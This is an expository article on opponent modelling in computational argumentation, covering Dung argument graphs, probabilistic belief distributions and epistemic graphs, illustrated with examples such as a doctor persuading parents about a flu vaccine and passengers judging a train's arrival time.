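# Modelling what other agents believe in argumentation and debate

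## Arguments, counterarguments and why a speaker models the listener

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form that a computer can reason about. Part of the field studies persuasion, in which one party (a person or a program) tries to get another to accept a claim by giving arguments for it and answering objections. The persuader rarely knows what the other party already believes or which objection keeps that party from accepting the claim, and so has to estimate. Researchers call this estimate an opponent model. The word "opponent" comes from work on competitive games and need not imply hostility. A doctor can keep an opponent model of a patient, for example. The agent that keeps the model is the modeller, and the agent it describes is the listener.

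A speaker may need to estimate what a listener believes in order to counter an argument the listener has not stated. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives the example of a health advisor who wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking. The student is reluctant and does not explain why, but from experience the advisor suspects one of two worries. The student may expect to become anxious without cigarettes, eat less and lose too much weight, or may expect to eat more and become anxious about gaining weight. The advisor can answer the first worry by pointing out that the programme includes free yoga classes, which help with the stress of withdrawal. That reply is much less useful for the second worry, so the advisor's choice of counterargument depends on which worry they think the student has.

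### Argument graphs and the ideal reasoner

An argument has premises and a claim that they are meant to establish. In conversation, people leave some of these parts unstated, and an argument with an unstated premise or claim is called an enthymeme. In an example from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), Paul tells Olga that his car is safe since it has an airbag, and leaves her to supply the premise that cars with airbags are usually safe.

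Much of the formal work ignores this inner structure. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, recorded only which arguments attack which. An argument graph in Dung's sense is a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. A diagram of the graph shows arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

The example that will serve throughout comes from Hunter, Polberg and Potyka (2019), in *Delegated Updates in Epistemic Graphs for Opponent Modelling*, and has three arguments:

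- A: The flu vaccine is safe for children.
- B: The vaccine contains a mercury compound.
- C: The children's vaccine no longer contains that compound.

C attacks B and B attacks A, so the graph is the chain C → B → A. (The medical details are only illustrative.) B is an enthymeme because it counts against A only for someone who supplies the unstated premise that the compound does harm.

An acceptability semantics is a rule that determines, for any graph, which arguments an ideal reasoner should accept. Dung's rules rest on two notions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. In the flu graph, {A, C} is admissible because A and C do not attack each other, C attacks A's only attacker,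 B, and C has no attackers. The set {A} is not admissible because A does not attack B, and {B} is not admissible because B does not attack C.

The grounded extension is the most cautious of Dung's answers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

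- F(∅) = {C}, because C has no attackers and so needs no defence.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, and the procedure stops.

The ideal reasoner accepts A and C and rejects B. If the conversation had ended with B, the same procedure would have returned {B} and rejected A. C therefore restores A, though it doesn't mention safety. Dung offered the theory as a formal account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

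The grounded extension is cautious when two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects the conflict. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who as a Republican was presumably not a pacifist and as a Quaker presumably was one. The grounded extension is empty here, while another of Dung's rules, the preferred extension (an admissible set not contained in any larger one), permits either conclusion. All of Dung's semantics select {A, C} for the flu chain, so the choice of rule makes no difference there.

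Support is a looser term than attack. C supports A by defending it against B. Hadjinikolis, Modgil and Black (2015), in *Building Support-based Opponent Models in Persuasion Dialogues*, call this reinstatement support. They distinguish it from logical support, where one argument's claim is a premise of another, or where two arguments share a claim. A clinical trial that found no harm in vaccinated children would logically support A, whether or not anyone had raised an objection. Dung's graphs have no arrow for logical support, but later researchers added one.

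### Three parents and one graph

Hunter and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts A to three parents in turn. Each parent disagrees and replies with B, the doctor answers with C, and the parent then reacts. A, B and C are worded the same each time. The parents place themselves on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Parent | View of A at the start | Reaction to C | View of A at the end |
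|---|---|---|---|
| First | Strongly disagrees | Believes it | Still disagrees |
| Second | Disagrees | Strongly disagrees | Even less convinced |
| Third | Somewhat disagrees | Believes it | Somewhat agrees |

These dialogues illustrate the difficulty but are not experimental data. The argument graph is identical in all three cases, so any rule that uses only the graph must give the same result for all three parents. The grounded extension contains A each time, which is wrong for the first two parents. It is only roughly right for the third, who "somewhat agrees", because an argument is either in the extension or not.

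The second parent's response is easier to understand, because he does not believe the doctor about C and so has no reason to give up B. The first parent's is more puzzling. This parent believes C and gives up B, the only objection anyone had raised, but moves just one step along the scale and still disagrees with A. Hunter and colleagues take the case to show that people cling harder to stronger opinions, and may keep a disbelief after someone has dealt with their original reasons for it.

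A defender of the ideal rule can reply that the graph is incomplete. Suppose the second parent privately holds a further argument D, that doctors should not be trusted about vaccines, and D attacks C. The grounded extension of the enlarged graph is then {B, D}, which excludes A, as observed. If the first parent privately holds some other objection E to the vaccine, the grounded extension is {C, E}, which also excludes A. These additions account for the rejection of A, but neither D nor E appears in the dialogues. The doctor could add them only by estimating what each parent thinks, that is, by building an opponent model. The additions also don't explain the degrees of agreement. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a given listener is biased or has an unspoken argument.

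A further reason not to expect too much of the grounded extension here is that it was never a theory of belief in the everyday sense. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective written 25 years after Dung's paper of the same title, separates what agents have to accept, given the arguments and attacks they know of, from what they may believe. For example, a person can accept a supreme court's decision without believing it is right. In some settings, the persuader needs only acceptance. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a judge, who has a duty to follow the law and try to be objective, and so can be modelled normatively, by how a judge ought to reason. Smokers have no such duty, and for them and for parents deciding about a vaccine, Hunter and colleagues recommend a descriptive model of how the person does reason. Hadoux and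 colleagues draw the same conclusion for their own persuasion program. They do not assume that its users follow any acceptability semantics, citing studies with people in which such semantics performed rather poorly.

### Dialogues, moves, protocols and strategies

We need a few terms to describe how a modeller would use an estimate of the listener's beliefs. A dialogue is a sequence of moves, and a move is a single contribution, such as making a claim, asking for grounds, giving an argument, conceding a point or retracting one. A protocol is the public set of rules that determines which moves are legal at each stage. Prakken defines it as a function that takes the dialogue so far, d, and returns the set P(d) of permitted next moves, with the dialogue ending when that set is empty. A participant's strategy is also a function, which returns one move for every legal dialogue in which it is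 that participant's turn.

In the conversation about Paul's car, Olga concedes that the car has an airbag but objects that, according to the newspapers, airbags sometimes expand without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga does not dispute this and instead brings up the car's very high maximum speed, and Paul gives in. Prakken notes that she could have stated both objections at the outset, leaving Paul with two attacks to counter. Both courses can be legal under one protocol, so choosing between them is a question of strategy, and the better choice depends on Paul.

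Protocols can treat participants differently. In many automated persuasion systems, the program presents arguments in its own words while the user picks replies from a menu. This means the program doesn't have to interpret free text, but it also limits what the program can learn, because a user whose real objection isn't on the menu can't state it.

The order of moves can matter as much as their content. In another example from Hunter and colleagues, a charity volunteer asks a passer-by outright for £10 to combat famine, and the passer-by replies that they are in a rush. In a second version, the volunteer first asks whether every child has the right not to be hungry, then explains that many parents struggle to provide food, and then asks whether £10 is a fair price for enough peanut paste to sustain a child for two or three weeks. The passer-by agrees to each point, and then to the same request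 for £10.

What a participant says in a dialogue also doesn't reliably show what they believe. Prakken separates commitments, which are the positions someone has publicly taken, from beliefs, which are private. The rules of the dialogue track commitments and assume no connection between them and beliefs. An accused person may defend their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty. Similarly, a parent may concede C to the doctor because they believe it or because they want to go home. The transcript records the same concession in either case, so the modeller has to infer the belief.

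### What an opponent model may contain

Beliefs are one of five components that Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, list for an opponent model. The others are abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy. For the doctor and a parent one might fill them in as follows:

- **Beliefs:** whether the parent believes that the vaccine contains mercury, and whether the parent would believe a doctor who denied it.
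- **Abilities:** what the parent is in a position to do in the conversation, such as which counterarguments the parent could put together.
- **Preferences:** what the parent ranks above what, for instance avoiding a rare side effect above avoiding influenza.
- **Objectives:** what the parent wants from the conversation, which may be reassurance, or a quick exit.
- **Strategy:** how the parent chooses moves, for example whether the most serious objection comes first or stays in reserve.

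*Mechanisms for Opponent Modelling* (Hadjinikolis, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) has an earlier list of four components, which includes "knowledge" instead of "beliefs" and omits preferences. The change from "knowledge" to "beliefs" matters because all three parents know of argument C once the doctor has stated it, but the second parent does not believe it. A model that stored only the arguments a listener knows would look the same for all three at the end of the conversation.

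A listener's preferences can also differ from their beliefs. Hadoux and colleagues use the term "concerns" for the things that matter to a listener, and give the example of a hospital fundraiser who stops someone near a university, probably a professor. The fundraiser can say that donations pay for innovative cancer research or for hearing equipment for deaf people. The professor may believe both statements equally, but the first is still the better choice if the professor cares more about research.

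The following discussion focuses on a listener's beliefs, including how strongly the listener holds them, what they depend on, and what the listener believes about the modeller. It covers the other four components where they affect the choice of a move. Much of the formal work concerns beliefs, and beliefs distinguish one parent from another in the flu example.

### Origins

According to Prakken, the modern study of formal dialogue systems probably began with two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. Computer scientists took up persuasion dialogues in the early 1990s, and Dung's graphs gave the field a common way to represent conflict between arguments in 1995. Models of the other party came later. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Régis Riveret and co-workers represented an opponent's possible knowledge as a set of arguments, assuming that every player knows all the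 arguments the others have advanced. *Arguing Using Opponent Models* (Oren and Norman, 2010) added the opponent's goals and allowed nested models, in which the opponent has a model of the modeller. Hadjinikolis and his colleagues complained in 2012 that researchers had mostly taken the opponent model for granted and left open how an agent would acquire one. *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) let the modeller be unsure which model of the opponent is correct and quantified that uncertainty. From about 2012, other researchers began attaching probabilities to the arguments themselves and interpreting them as degrees of belief. A doctor can use such probabilities to represent, for instance, that the first parent is nearly certain of C but still doubts A, which the grounded extension could not express.

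## Representing how strongly another agent believes an argument

*A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Thimm, 2012) replaces the single set of accepted arguments with probabilities for all the sets that an agent might accept. Thimm interprets these probabilities as subjective, meaning that they express how strongly the agent believes in each set.

### Belief in a set and belief in an argument

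A belief distribution P gives every subset of the arguments in a graph a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. One can think of each subset as a possible state of affairs in which exactly those arguments are acceptable. The belief in a single argument X is the total over the subsets that contain it:

P(X) = Σ P(E), summing over every set E that contains X.

If the doctor kept only A (the vaccine is safe) and B (it contains a mercury compound) in the model, a parent's beliefs might look like this:

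| Set | Probability |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.1 |
| {A} | 0.5 |
| {B} | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.2 |

If a parent assigns probability 0.5 to accepting only argument A and 0.2 to accepting both A and its attacker B, which the definition permits, then the parent's belief in A is P(A) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, warn against confusing P(A) with P({A}), the probability of the set {A}. P({A}) = 0.5 is the parent's belief that A is acceptable and B is not, while P(A) is the belief that A is acceptable whether or not B is.

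In *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, Hunter and Thimm (2014) say that an agent believes an argument if its probability is above 0.5, disbelieves it if the probability is below 0.5, and does neither at exactly 0.5. They call the set of believed arguments the epistemic extension. Arguments with probabilities of 0.51 and 1 both belong to this set, but the difference in strength is still kept in the probability distribution. The parents' seven-point scale converts naturally to the values 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, with the midpoint at 0.5.

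A value of 0.5 for B is ambiguous, because the doctor would assign it both to a parent who has never thought about mercury and to one who has read both sides and finds them evenly matched. The number also does not show how confident the doctor is in the estimate. Some modellers express that confidence with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of P(B) is.

### Knowing an argument and believing it

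The epistemic approach treats probability as degree of belief. In the main alternative, the constellations approach, the modeller assigns probabilities to whole argument graphs, each of which might be the one the other agent has in mind, and then applies an acceptability semantics to each graph. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) recommends the constellations approach when one agent is unsure which arguments and attacks another agent is aware of.

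The two approaches give different numbers for the second parent, who knows argument C (the children's vaccine no longer contains the compound) but strongly disagrees with it. Under the constellations approach, the graph C → B → A has probability 1 and its grounded extension is {A, C}, so the probability that the parent accepts C is also 1. Under the epistemic approach, the doctor would set P(C) at perhaps 0.1. The constellations probability would fall if the doctor added to the graph an unspoken argument against C, like D in the previous section.

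The constellations approach is more useful before the conversation starts. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a parent has heard about mercury. If the parent hasn't, their graph contains only A and they accept it; if they have, it also contains B and they reject A. The doctor therefore gives A a 0.7 chance of acceptance. This happens to equal the P(A) in the table above, but there it describes a parent who leans towards A without being sure. Here the parent either accepts or rejects A outright, and the doctor doesn't know which.

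A similar distinction applies to enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated premises. In *On Relating Abstract and Structured Probabilistic Argumentation*, Prakken (2017) describes a listener who can think of two premises that a speaker may have left unstated. The listener can estimate how probable it is that the speaker meant each completed argument, but the more probable one may be the weaker argument.

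### Conditions on a belief distribution

Nothing yet connects the parent's beliefs to the attacks in the graph. Hunter and Thimm list conditions that make this connection, most of which limit how strongly an agent can believe an argument based on how strongly it believes the argument's attackers. The table below shows whether these conditions hold for a listener with P(C) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A) = 0.7 in the chain C → B → A.

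| Condition | Requirement | Result for this listener |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | If X attacks Y and P(X) > 0.5, then P(Y) ≤ 0.5 | Met |
| Coherent | If X attacks Y, then P(X) ≤ 1 − P(Y) | Fails for both attacks: 0.8 > 0.6 and 0.4 > 0.3 |
| Semi-founded | If X has no attackers, P(X) ≥ 0.5 | Met, as P(C) = 0.8 |
| Founded | If X has no attackers, P(X) = 1 | Fails at C |
| Semi-optimistic | If X has attackers, P(X) ≥ 1 − the sum of their probabilities | Met: 0.4 ≥ 0.2 and 0.7 ≥ 0.6 |
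| Optimistic | The same inequality for every X, with or without attackers | Fails at C, where the sum is 0 and the inequality requires P(C) ≥ 1 |

Coherence implies rationality. If X attacks Y and P(X) is above 0.5, a coherent listener's P(Y) is at most 1 − P(X), which is below 0.5. The converse fails, because the listener in the table is rational but not coherent. A rational listener does not believe both an argument and its attacker, and this listener's epistemic extension is {A, C}, the same conflict-free set that the ideal reasoner accepts. But the listener gives B a probability of 0.4 and its attacker C a probability of 0.8, which violates coherence. These probabilities add up to 1.2, so the sets that contain both B and C must together have a probability of at least 0.2.

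Rationality and coherence only limit how much a listener may believe, so someone who gives every argument probability 0 satisfies both. Hunter and Thimm want to allow for such a person, for example a viewer who dismisses everything said in a television debate. Foundedness and optimism instead require a minimum of belief. A distribution that is both coherent and optimistic is called justifiable, and in the vaccine chain only one set of values qualifies. C has no attackers, so optimism requires P(C) = 1. Coherence then requires P(B) = 0, and optimism requires P(A) = 1. The same reasoning fixes every value at 0 or 1 in any finite graph without cycles of attacks. Intermediate values are possible when arguments attack each other in a circle, as in the Nixon example, where the two probabilities may take any values that sum to 1. Justifiability is therefore too strict for most listeners a persuader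 will meet.

The weaker conditions are more informative, because they separate the three parents from the earlier example. Suppose the doctor estimates their beliefs at the end of the conversation as follows:

| Parent | P(C) | P(B) | P(A) | Weaker conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Semi-optimistic |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Semi-founded |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | None |

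All three are coherent. The second parent rejects C although nobody has attacked it, and the rest of his beliefs follow in good order. The first parent's P(A) is far below the 0.9 that semi-optimism requires when P(B) is 0.1. (These values are only illustrative, and whether real people meet the conditions is an empirical matter.)

Hunter and Thimm also consider a stricter version of coherence, called involutary, where P(X) must equal 1 − P(Y) whenever X attacks Y. All attackers of the same argument must then have the same probability. Potyka (2020), in *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks*, suggests that this may be too strong, since one attacker may itself be under attack while another is not. Hunter and Thimm call such conditions over-constrained. They find rational distributions an appealing alternative to Dung's extensions, because these distributions give the audience more freedom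 and still respect the graph. All of these conditions apply to every attack in the same way, but a modeller who knows more about a particular listener can write constraints for that listener alone.

### Filling in missing beliefs

A doctor will rarely have an estimate for every argument. Suppose the doctor estimates from a parent's answers that P(C) = 0.8 but has no information about A or B. One cautious option is to work out which values remain possible. If the doctor assumes that the parent is coherent, P(B) lies between 0 and 0.2. P(A) can still be anything from 0 to 1, because P(B) may be 0, which would place no limit on P(A).

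To get single numbers, Hunter and Thimm propose choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit. The entropy of P is

H(P) = −Σ P(E) log P(E),

where the sum runs over all subsets E and 0 log 0 counts as 0. Entropy is 0 when one set has all the probability and is greatest when every set is equally probable. Thimm describes the maximum-entropy choice as being "as unbiased as possible". In the vaccine chain it gives the following results:

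| Conditions assumed | P(C) | P(B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coherent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Coherent and semi-optimistic | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With no conditions, maximum entropy treats the doctor's ignorance about B and A as the parent's indifference. Adding coherence lowers B to 0.2, the permitted value nearest to 0.5. In the last row, the conditions alone determine all three numbers. The estimate for A, which the doctor most wants to know, depends heavily on how orderly the doctor thinks the parent's reasoning is. For someone like the first parent, who believes C and rejects A, an estimate of 0.5 for A is too high, and 0.8 is even further off. If the doctor assumes justifiability and has no estimates, maximum entropy gives the same answer as an ideal reasoner. Thimm proved that under these assumptions it always matches the grounded extension, with 0.5 for the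 arguments that the extension leaves undecided.

The method can also fail to give a single answer. It always gives exactly one if some distribution fits and the fitting distributions form a closed, convex set, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Distributions that are coherent, founded or optimistic form such sets, but rational ones do not. Hunter and Thimm show this with an argument X that attacks Y. One rational listener has P(X) = 1 and P(Y) = 0.4, and another has 0.4 and 0.8. A listener with the average of these beliefs, 0.7 and 0.6, would believe both arguments and so would not be rational. If a modeller knows only that a rational listener's beliefs in X and Y sum to 1.2, then 0.7 and 0.5 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.7, and entropy doesn't distinguish between them.

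Sometimes no distribution satisfies both an estimate and an assumed condition. For example, foundedness requires P(C) = 1, so the doctor cannot assume it and also set P(C) = 0.8. Hunter and Thimm (2017), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, measure how far such estimates conflict with the graph and give a method for reasoning despite the conflict. The modeller still has to judge whether the estimate was wrong or the listener does not meet the condition.

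A less obvious assumption is that beliefs in different arguments are independent. In *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)*, Potyka (2018) proved that when constraints set linear limits on beliefs in single arguments, as coherence does, the maximum-entropy distribution treats the arguments as independent, so the probability of any combination is a product. In the coherent row of the table, the belief that A and B are both acceptable is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, even though B attacks A. P(A) is also 0.5 whether or not one supposes that C is acceptable. A doctor who used this distribution to predict what would happen if the parent became certain of C would therefore find no change in belief in A, even though C was stated to restore that belief. Potyka warns that these independence assumptions can produce counterintuitive probabilities.

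*smProbLog* (2023) offers an alternative to maximum entropy for arriving at one distribution. It translates the argument graph into a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules and facts with probabilities attached. The program determines the distribution, so the choice among distributions is replaced by a choice of rules and probabilities.

### The cost of a full distribution

A graph with n arguments has 2^n subsets, and a belief distribution needs a probability for each. The vaccine chain needs 8 probabilities, ten arguments need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion, which is too many for anyone to estimate from a conversation.

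A probability labelling avoids this by storing one number per argument, so thirty arguments need thirty numbers. Each labelling stands for all the distributions that give those beliefs in the single arguments, and there is always at least one, the product distribution described above. For questions about single arguments, the labelling and the full distribution give the same answers. Potyka used this to show that a computer can, in polynomial time, check whether a set of linear constraints on these beliefs is consistent and find the highest and lowest belief in an argument that they allow. Researchers had conjectured that these problems were intractable. The coherent, founded and optimistic conditions and the weaker forms of the last two are all linear constraints of this kind. Rationality is an if-then rule, and Potyka left open whether an equally fast method exists for it. *Polynomial-time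 Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) extends the approach to revising beliefs after a move in a dialogue.

What a labelling loses is any record of which beliefs go together. Consider two parents who both have P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.5:

- One parent gives {A} and {B} probability 0.5 each. For this parent the vaccine is safe or it contains mercury, and never both.
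- The other gives ∅ and {A, B} probability 0.5 each. This parent may have read both claims in the same leaflet and be unsure whether to trust it.

If the doctor refutes B, the first of these parents should become certain of A, because {A} is the only remaining possibility. The second should reject A, because only ∅ remains. The labelling is the same for both parents, so a doctor who relied on it could not predict that the same reply would lead one to accept A and the other to reject it.

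A model can keep some of this information by also storing beliefs about pairs of arguments. Thirty arguments make 435 pairs, each with four combinations of accepted and rejected, for a total of 1,740 numbers. But the tables for different pairs can agree on every argument they share and still not fit any single distribution over all the arguments. In an example from Potyka's report, the listener always judges X and Y the same way, and Y and Z the same way, but always judges X and Z differently. Potyka also proved that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no polynomial-length list of linear checks can exclude every such case.

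Markov networks are another compromise. They build a distribution by multiplying factors that each involve only a few arguments, so neighbours in the graph can depend on one another. Potyka used an existing software library to compute the probabilities for randomly generated graphs of 60 arguments in seconds. His factors encode acceptability semantics, so the results describe which positions the semantics allows. A modeller would need different factors to describe a particular parent, and Potyka suggests that the modeller could learn them from data.

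### What the number measures

Prakken (2018) objects in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* that the probability of an argument has no clear meaning. Probability theory deals with the truth of statements or the outcomes of events, and an argument is generally neither a statement nor an event. The statement "the car is safe" can be true or false, but it is unclear what it would mean for the argument "the car is safe because it has an airbag" to be true to degree 0.7.

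Hunter and Thimm (2017) interpret the number assigned to a deductive argument as a combination of the agent's belief in the premises, in the claim, and in the derivation of the claim from the premises. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm adopt much the same interpretation. It leaves open how to combine these beliefs, and different ways of combining them support different conditions.

Prakken's own proposal is to define an argument's strength as the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true. If each step depends only on the one before, this is the product of the strengths of the premises and steps. In one of his examples, someone seems to see smoke and concludes that there is smoke, and then that there is fire. If both steps have strength 0.7, the argument has strength 0.49. This is below 0.5 even though no one has attacked the argument, so the founded and semi-founded conditions both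 fail. The conclusion may still be more probable than the argument, because there could be a fire for other reasons. Similarly, a parent may disbelieve an argument for the safety of the vaccine and still believe that the vaccine is safe.

Rationality and coherence can fail as well. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but 75 per cent of English-speaking academics who live there do not. For one such academic, the first figure gives an argument of strength 0.9 that she speaks Danish, and the second gives one of strength 0.75 that she doesn't. The arguments attack each other, yet both strengths exceed 0.5. Prakken traces the problem to the first argument's hidden assumption that academics are like everyone else in Denmark, which the second figure contradicts. If both strengths come from one consistent probability distribution over the statements, coherence and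 rationality hold whenever the arguments have contradictory conclusions. They can still fail when one argument attacks only the other's inference, because everything stated in both arguments may then be true. The founded and optimistic conditions can also fail with a single distribution, and Prakken concludes that the conditions can't all be minimum requirements of rationality.

Prakken (2017) examined a different measure, in which an argument's strength is the probability of its conclusion given all the evidence. For example, in a criminal case, a psychological report supports a motive with probability 0.89, and the motive together with a DNA match supports guilt with probability 0.95. The whole argument is therefore stronger than the part about motive, which could not happen if strength were the probability that all the argument's statements are true. With the measure Prakken examined,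 a listener can violate the rationality condition when one argument attacks an intermediate step of another, but not when it attacks the final conclusion.

The objection matters for the listener with P(C) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A) = 0.7, who was incoherent about both attacks. B and C contradict each other as statements about the children's vaccine, so the listener is mistaken to give them probabilities that sum to 1.2. Whether the probabilities of A and B conflict depends on what P(B) measures. If it is the belief that the vaccine contains a mercury compound, 0.4 and 0.7 are reasonable, because the listener can consistently hold that the vaccine contains the compound and is safe, perhaps because the amount is tiny. If P(B) also covers the unstated premise that the compound does harm and the conclusion that the vaccine is unsafe, the two numbers conflict. A doctor who asks a parent to rate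 B on a scale won't know which of these beliefs the answer expresses unless the question states the missing premise.

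## Representing the reasons behind another agent's beliefs

Conditions such as coherence apply the same rule to every attack, but a listener may take one objection seriously and ignore another, and two listeners may disagree about which to take seriously. Hunter and colleagues proposed epistemic graphs to let modellers describe these differences.

### Two passengers on one train

Their example concerns Jack and Jill, who are travelling to work on the same train and have the same four arguments to consider. (The letters now stand for these arguments and not for the ones about the vaccine.)

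- A: The train will arrive at 2 p.m., because the timetable gives 2 p.m.
- B: This service normally arrives a little late.
- C: The train seems to be travelling more slowly than normal.
- D: The live travel app lists the train as on time.

B, C and D are enthymemes with unstated claims, and the two passengers complete them differently. Jack, a regular on the line, takes B and C to mean that the train will be a bit late. For him, both therefore attack A, and C matters most because it concerns today's journey. He has found the app unreliable, so he takes D to mean only that the app predicts an arrival on time. He is certain that it does, but this doesn't change his belief in A.

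Jill is using the service for the first time and has an important meeting. She heard B from a fellow passenger and takes it to mean that the timetable is inaccurate. Her previous town had a faster line, so she hears C as a remark about the condition of the tracks here that has no bearing on A. The app has always served her well, so she takes D to support A. She will believe A as long as she believes D more strongly than B.

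Epistemic constraints can record that Jack gives C more weight than B and that Jill weighs D against B. A modeller could not record either fact by drawing a separate argument graph for each passenger and leaving out the arrows that passenger ignores.

### The language of constraints

An epistemic graph has three parts: an argument graph, labels on its arrows, and a set of constraints. The label + marks support, − marks attack, and * marks a dependence that is neither. An arrow may carry more than one label. The modeller builds constraints in stages:

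| Expression | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Arguments joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) | B ∧ ¬C |
| Operational formula | Probabilities of terms, added or subtracted | p(D) − p(B) |
| Epistemic atom | An operational formula compared with a number | p(D) − p(B) > 0 |
| Epistemic formula | Atoms joined by "and", "or", "not" or "if … then" (→) | p(D) − p(B) > 0 → p(A) > 0.5 |

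An epistemic constraint is an epistemic formula that contains at least one argument. The formula in the last row could serve as a constraint for Jill.

The probability of a term is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets of arguments that make the term true. P(B ∧ ¬C), for instance, is the sum for the sets that contain B and lack C. Negating an argument is different from negating a whole atom. The atom p(¬A) > 0.5 means that the listener disbelieves A, while ¬(p(A) > 0.5) means only that the listener does not believe A, so p(A) could be exactly 0.5.

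A belief distribution satisfies an atom if the comparison is true of its probabilities. Write Sat(φ) for the set of all distributions that satisfy φ. Sat(φ ∧ ψ) is the intersection of Sat(φ) and Sat(ψ), Sat(φ ∨ ψ) is their union, and Sat(¬φ) is the complement of Sat(φ). A distribution satisfies a set of constraints if it satisfies every constraint in the set. Adding a constraint can remove distributions but never add any, and if no distribution remains, the constraints are inconsistent.

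Terms let a modeller state which beliefs go together. The two parents in the previous section had the same belief in A and the same belief in B, but the constraint p(A ∧ B) = 0 holds only for the parent who never accepts both vaccine arguments together. The modeller can also apply the earlier conditions to one arrow at a time. For example, coherence for a single attack of X on Y is the constraint p(X) + p(Y) ≤ 1, which the modeller can impose only on the attacks that a listener respects.

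For Jack, it helps to have numbers in front of the probabilities. The original language only adds and subtracts, but in their paper on delegated updates Hunter and colleagues use a linear version that permits such coefficients. A plausible pair of constraints for Jack is then

p(A) + 0.25p(B) + 0.75p(C) ≤ 1 and p(D) = 1.

The first formula gives C three times the weight of B, and the second records Jack's certainty about what the app shows. These formulas and the one for Jill are illustrations, because Hunter and colleagues describe the two passengers only in words. Suppose both passengers give the same answers to a questionnaire about B, C and D: P(B) = 0.6, P(C) = 0.8 and P(D) = 1. Jack's belief in A can then be at most 1 − 0.15 − 0.6 = 0.25, but Jill's must be above 0.5 because she believes D more than B.

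### Terry, and a model that gives a range

The delegated-updates paper has a third passenger, Terry, for whom Hunter and colleagues do write out constraints:

1. p(A) + 0.5p(B) + 0.5p(C) ≤ 1
2. p(A) + 0.5p(B) + 0.5p(C) − p(D) ≥ 0
3. p(B) ≥ 0.65

B and C attack A, so constraint 1 sets an upper limit on Terry's belief in A, which falls as the average belief in B and C rises. D supports A, so constraint 2 sets a lower limit, which rises with the belief in D and falls as the average belief in B and C rises. Constraint 3 represents the fact that Terry, who regularly travels on this line, thinks the train is normally late.

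Suppose Terry has P(B) = 0.65, P(C) = 0.2 and P(D) = 0.5. The average belief in B and C is (0.65 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.425, and so

- by constraint 1, P(A) ≤ 1 − 0.425 = 0.575;
- by constraint 2, P(A) ≥ 0.5 − 0.425 = 0.075.

Hunter and colleagues give 0.45 as a satisfying value for P(A), but 0.1 or 0.55 would also satisfy the constraints. Because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, the modeller cannot say whether Terry believes that the train will arrive at 2 p.m. The model does rule out Terry being nearly sure either way. If P(C) were 0.5, the average would be 0.575 and the ceiling on P(A) would drop to 0.425, so Terry would have to disbelieve A.

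A modeller who wanted a single number could use maximum entropy to get P(A) = 0.5, but this would hide the range of values the constraints allow.

As long as the floor is not below 0, the width of the range is 1 − P(D), so the range narrows as P(D) rises. If Terry were certain of what the app shows, it would shrink to a single value, 0.575. Nothing in the story suggests that trust in an app makes a passenger's other beliefs more predictable. The narrowing is a side effect of the particular formulas, and a modeller who writes constraints by hand has to look out for such effects.

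Terry's suggested belief of 0.45 in A also breaks the earlier conditions, since coherence would require P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B) = 0.35. Because constraint 1 averages belief in the attackers, an attacker that Terry finds convincing can lower belief in A much less if Terry rejects another attacker. With P(B) = 1 and P(C) = 0, P(A) could still be as high as 0.5.

### Relations that are neither attack nor support

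The label * is for arguments whose influence changes direction. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, an organiser is forming a Red team and a Blue team from specialists. Four arguments, C, D, E and F, each concern one specialist, and all four support the Blue team. The Red team needs C, D and exactly one of E and F. One can write the last requirement, with R for the argument that the Red team should go ahead, as

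p(R) > 0.5 → (p(E) > 0.5 ∧ p(F) ≤ 0.5) ∨ (p(E) ≤ 0.5 ∧ p(F) > 0.5).

Coming to believe E removes an obstacle to R for an organiser who does not believe F, but rules R out for one who already does. A persuader who stored the arrow from E to R as support would make things worse by arguing for E when the organiser already believes F.

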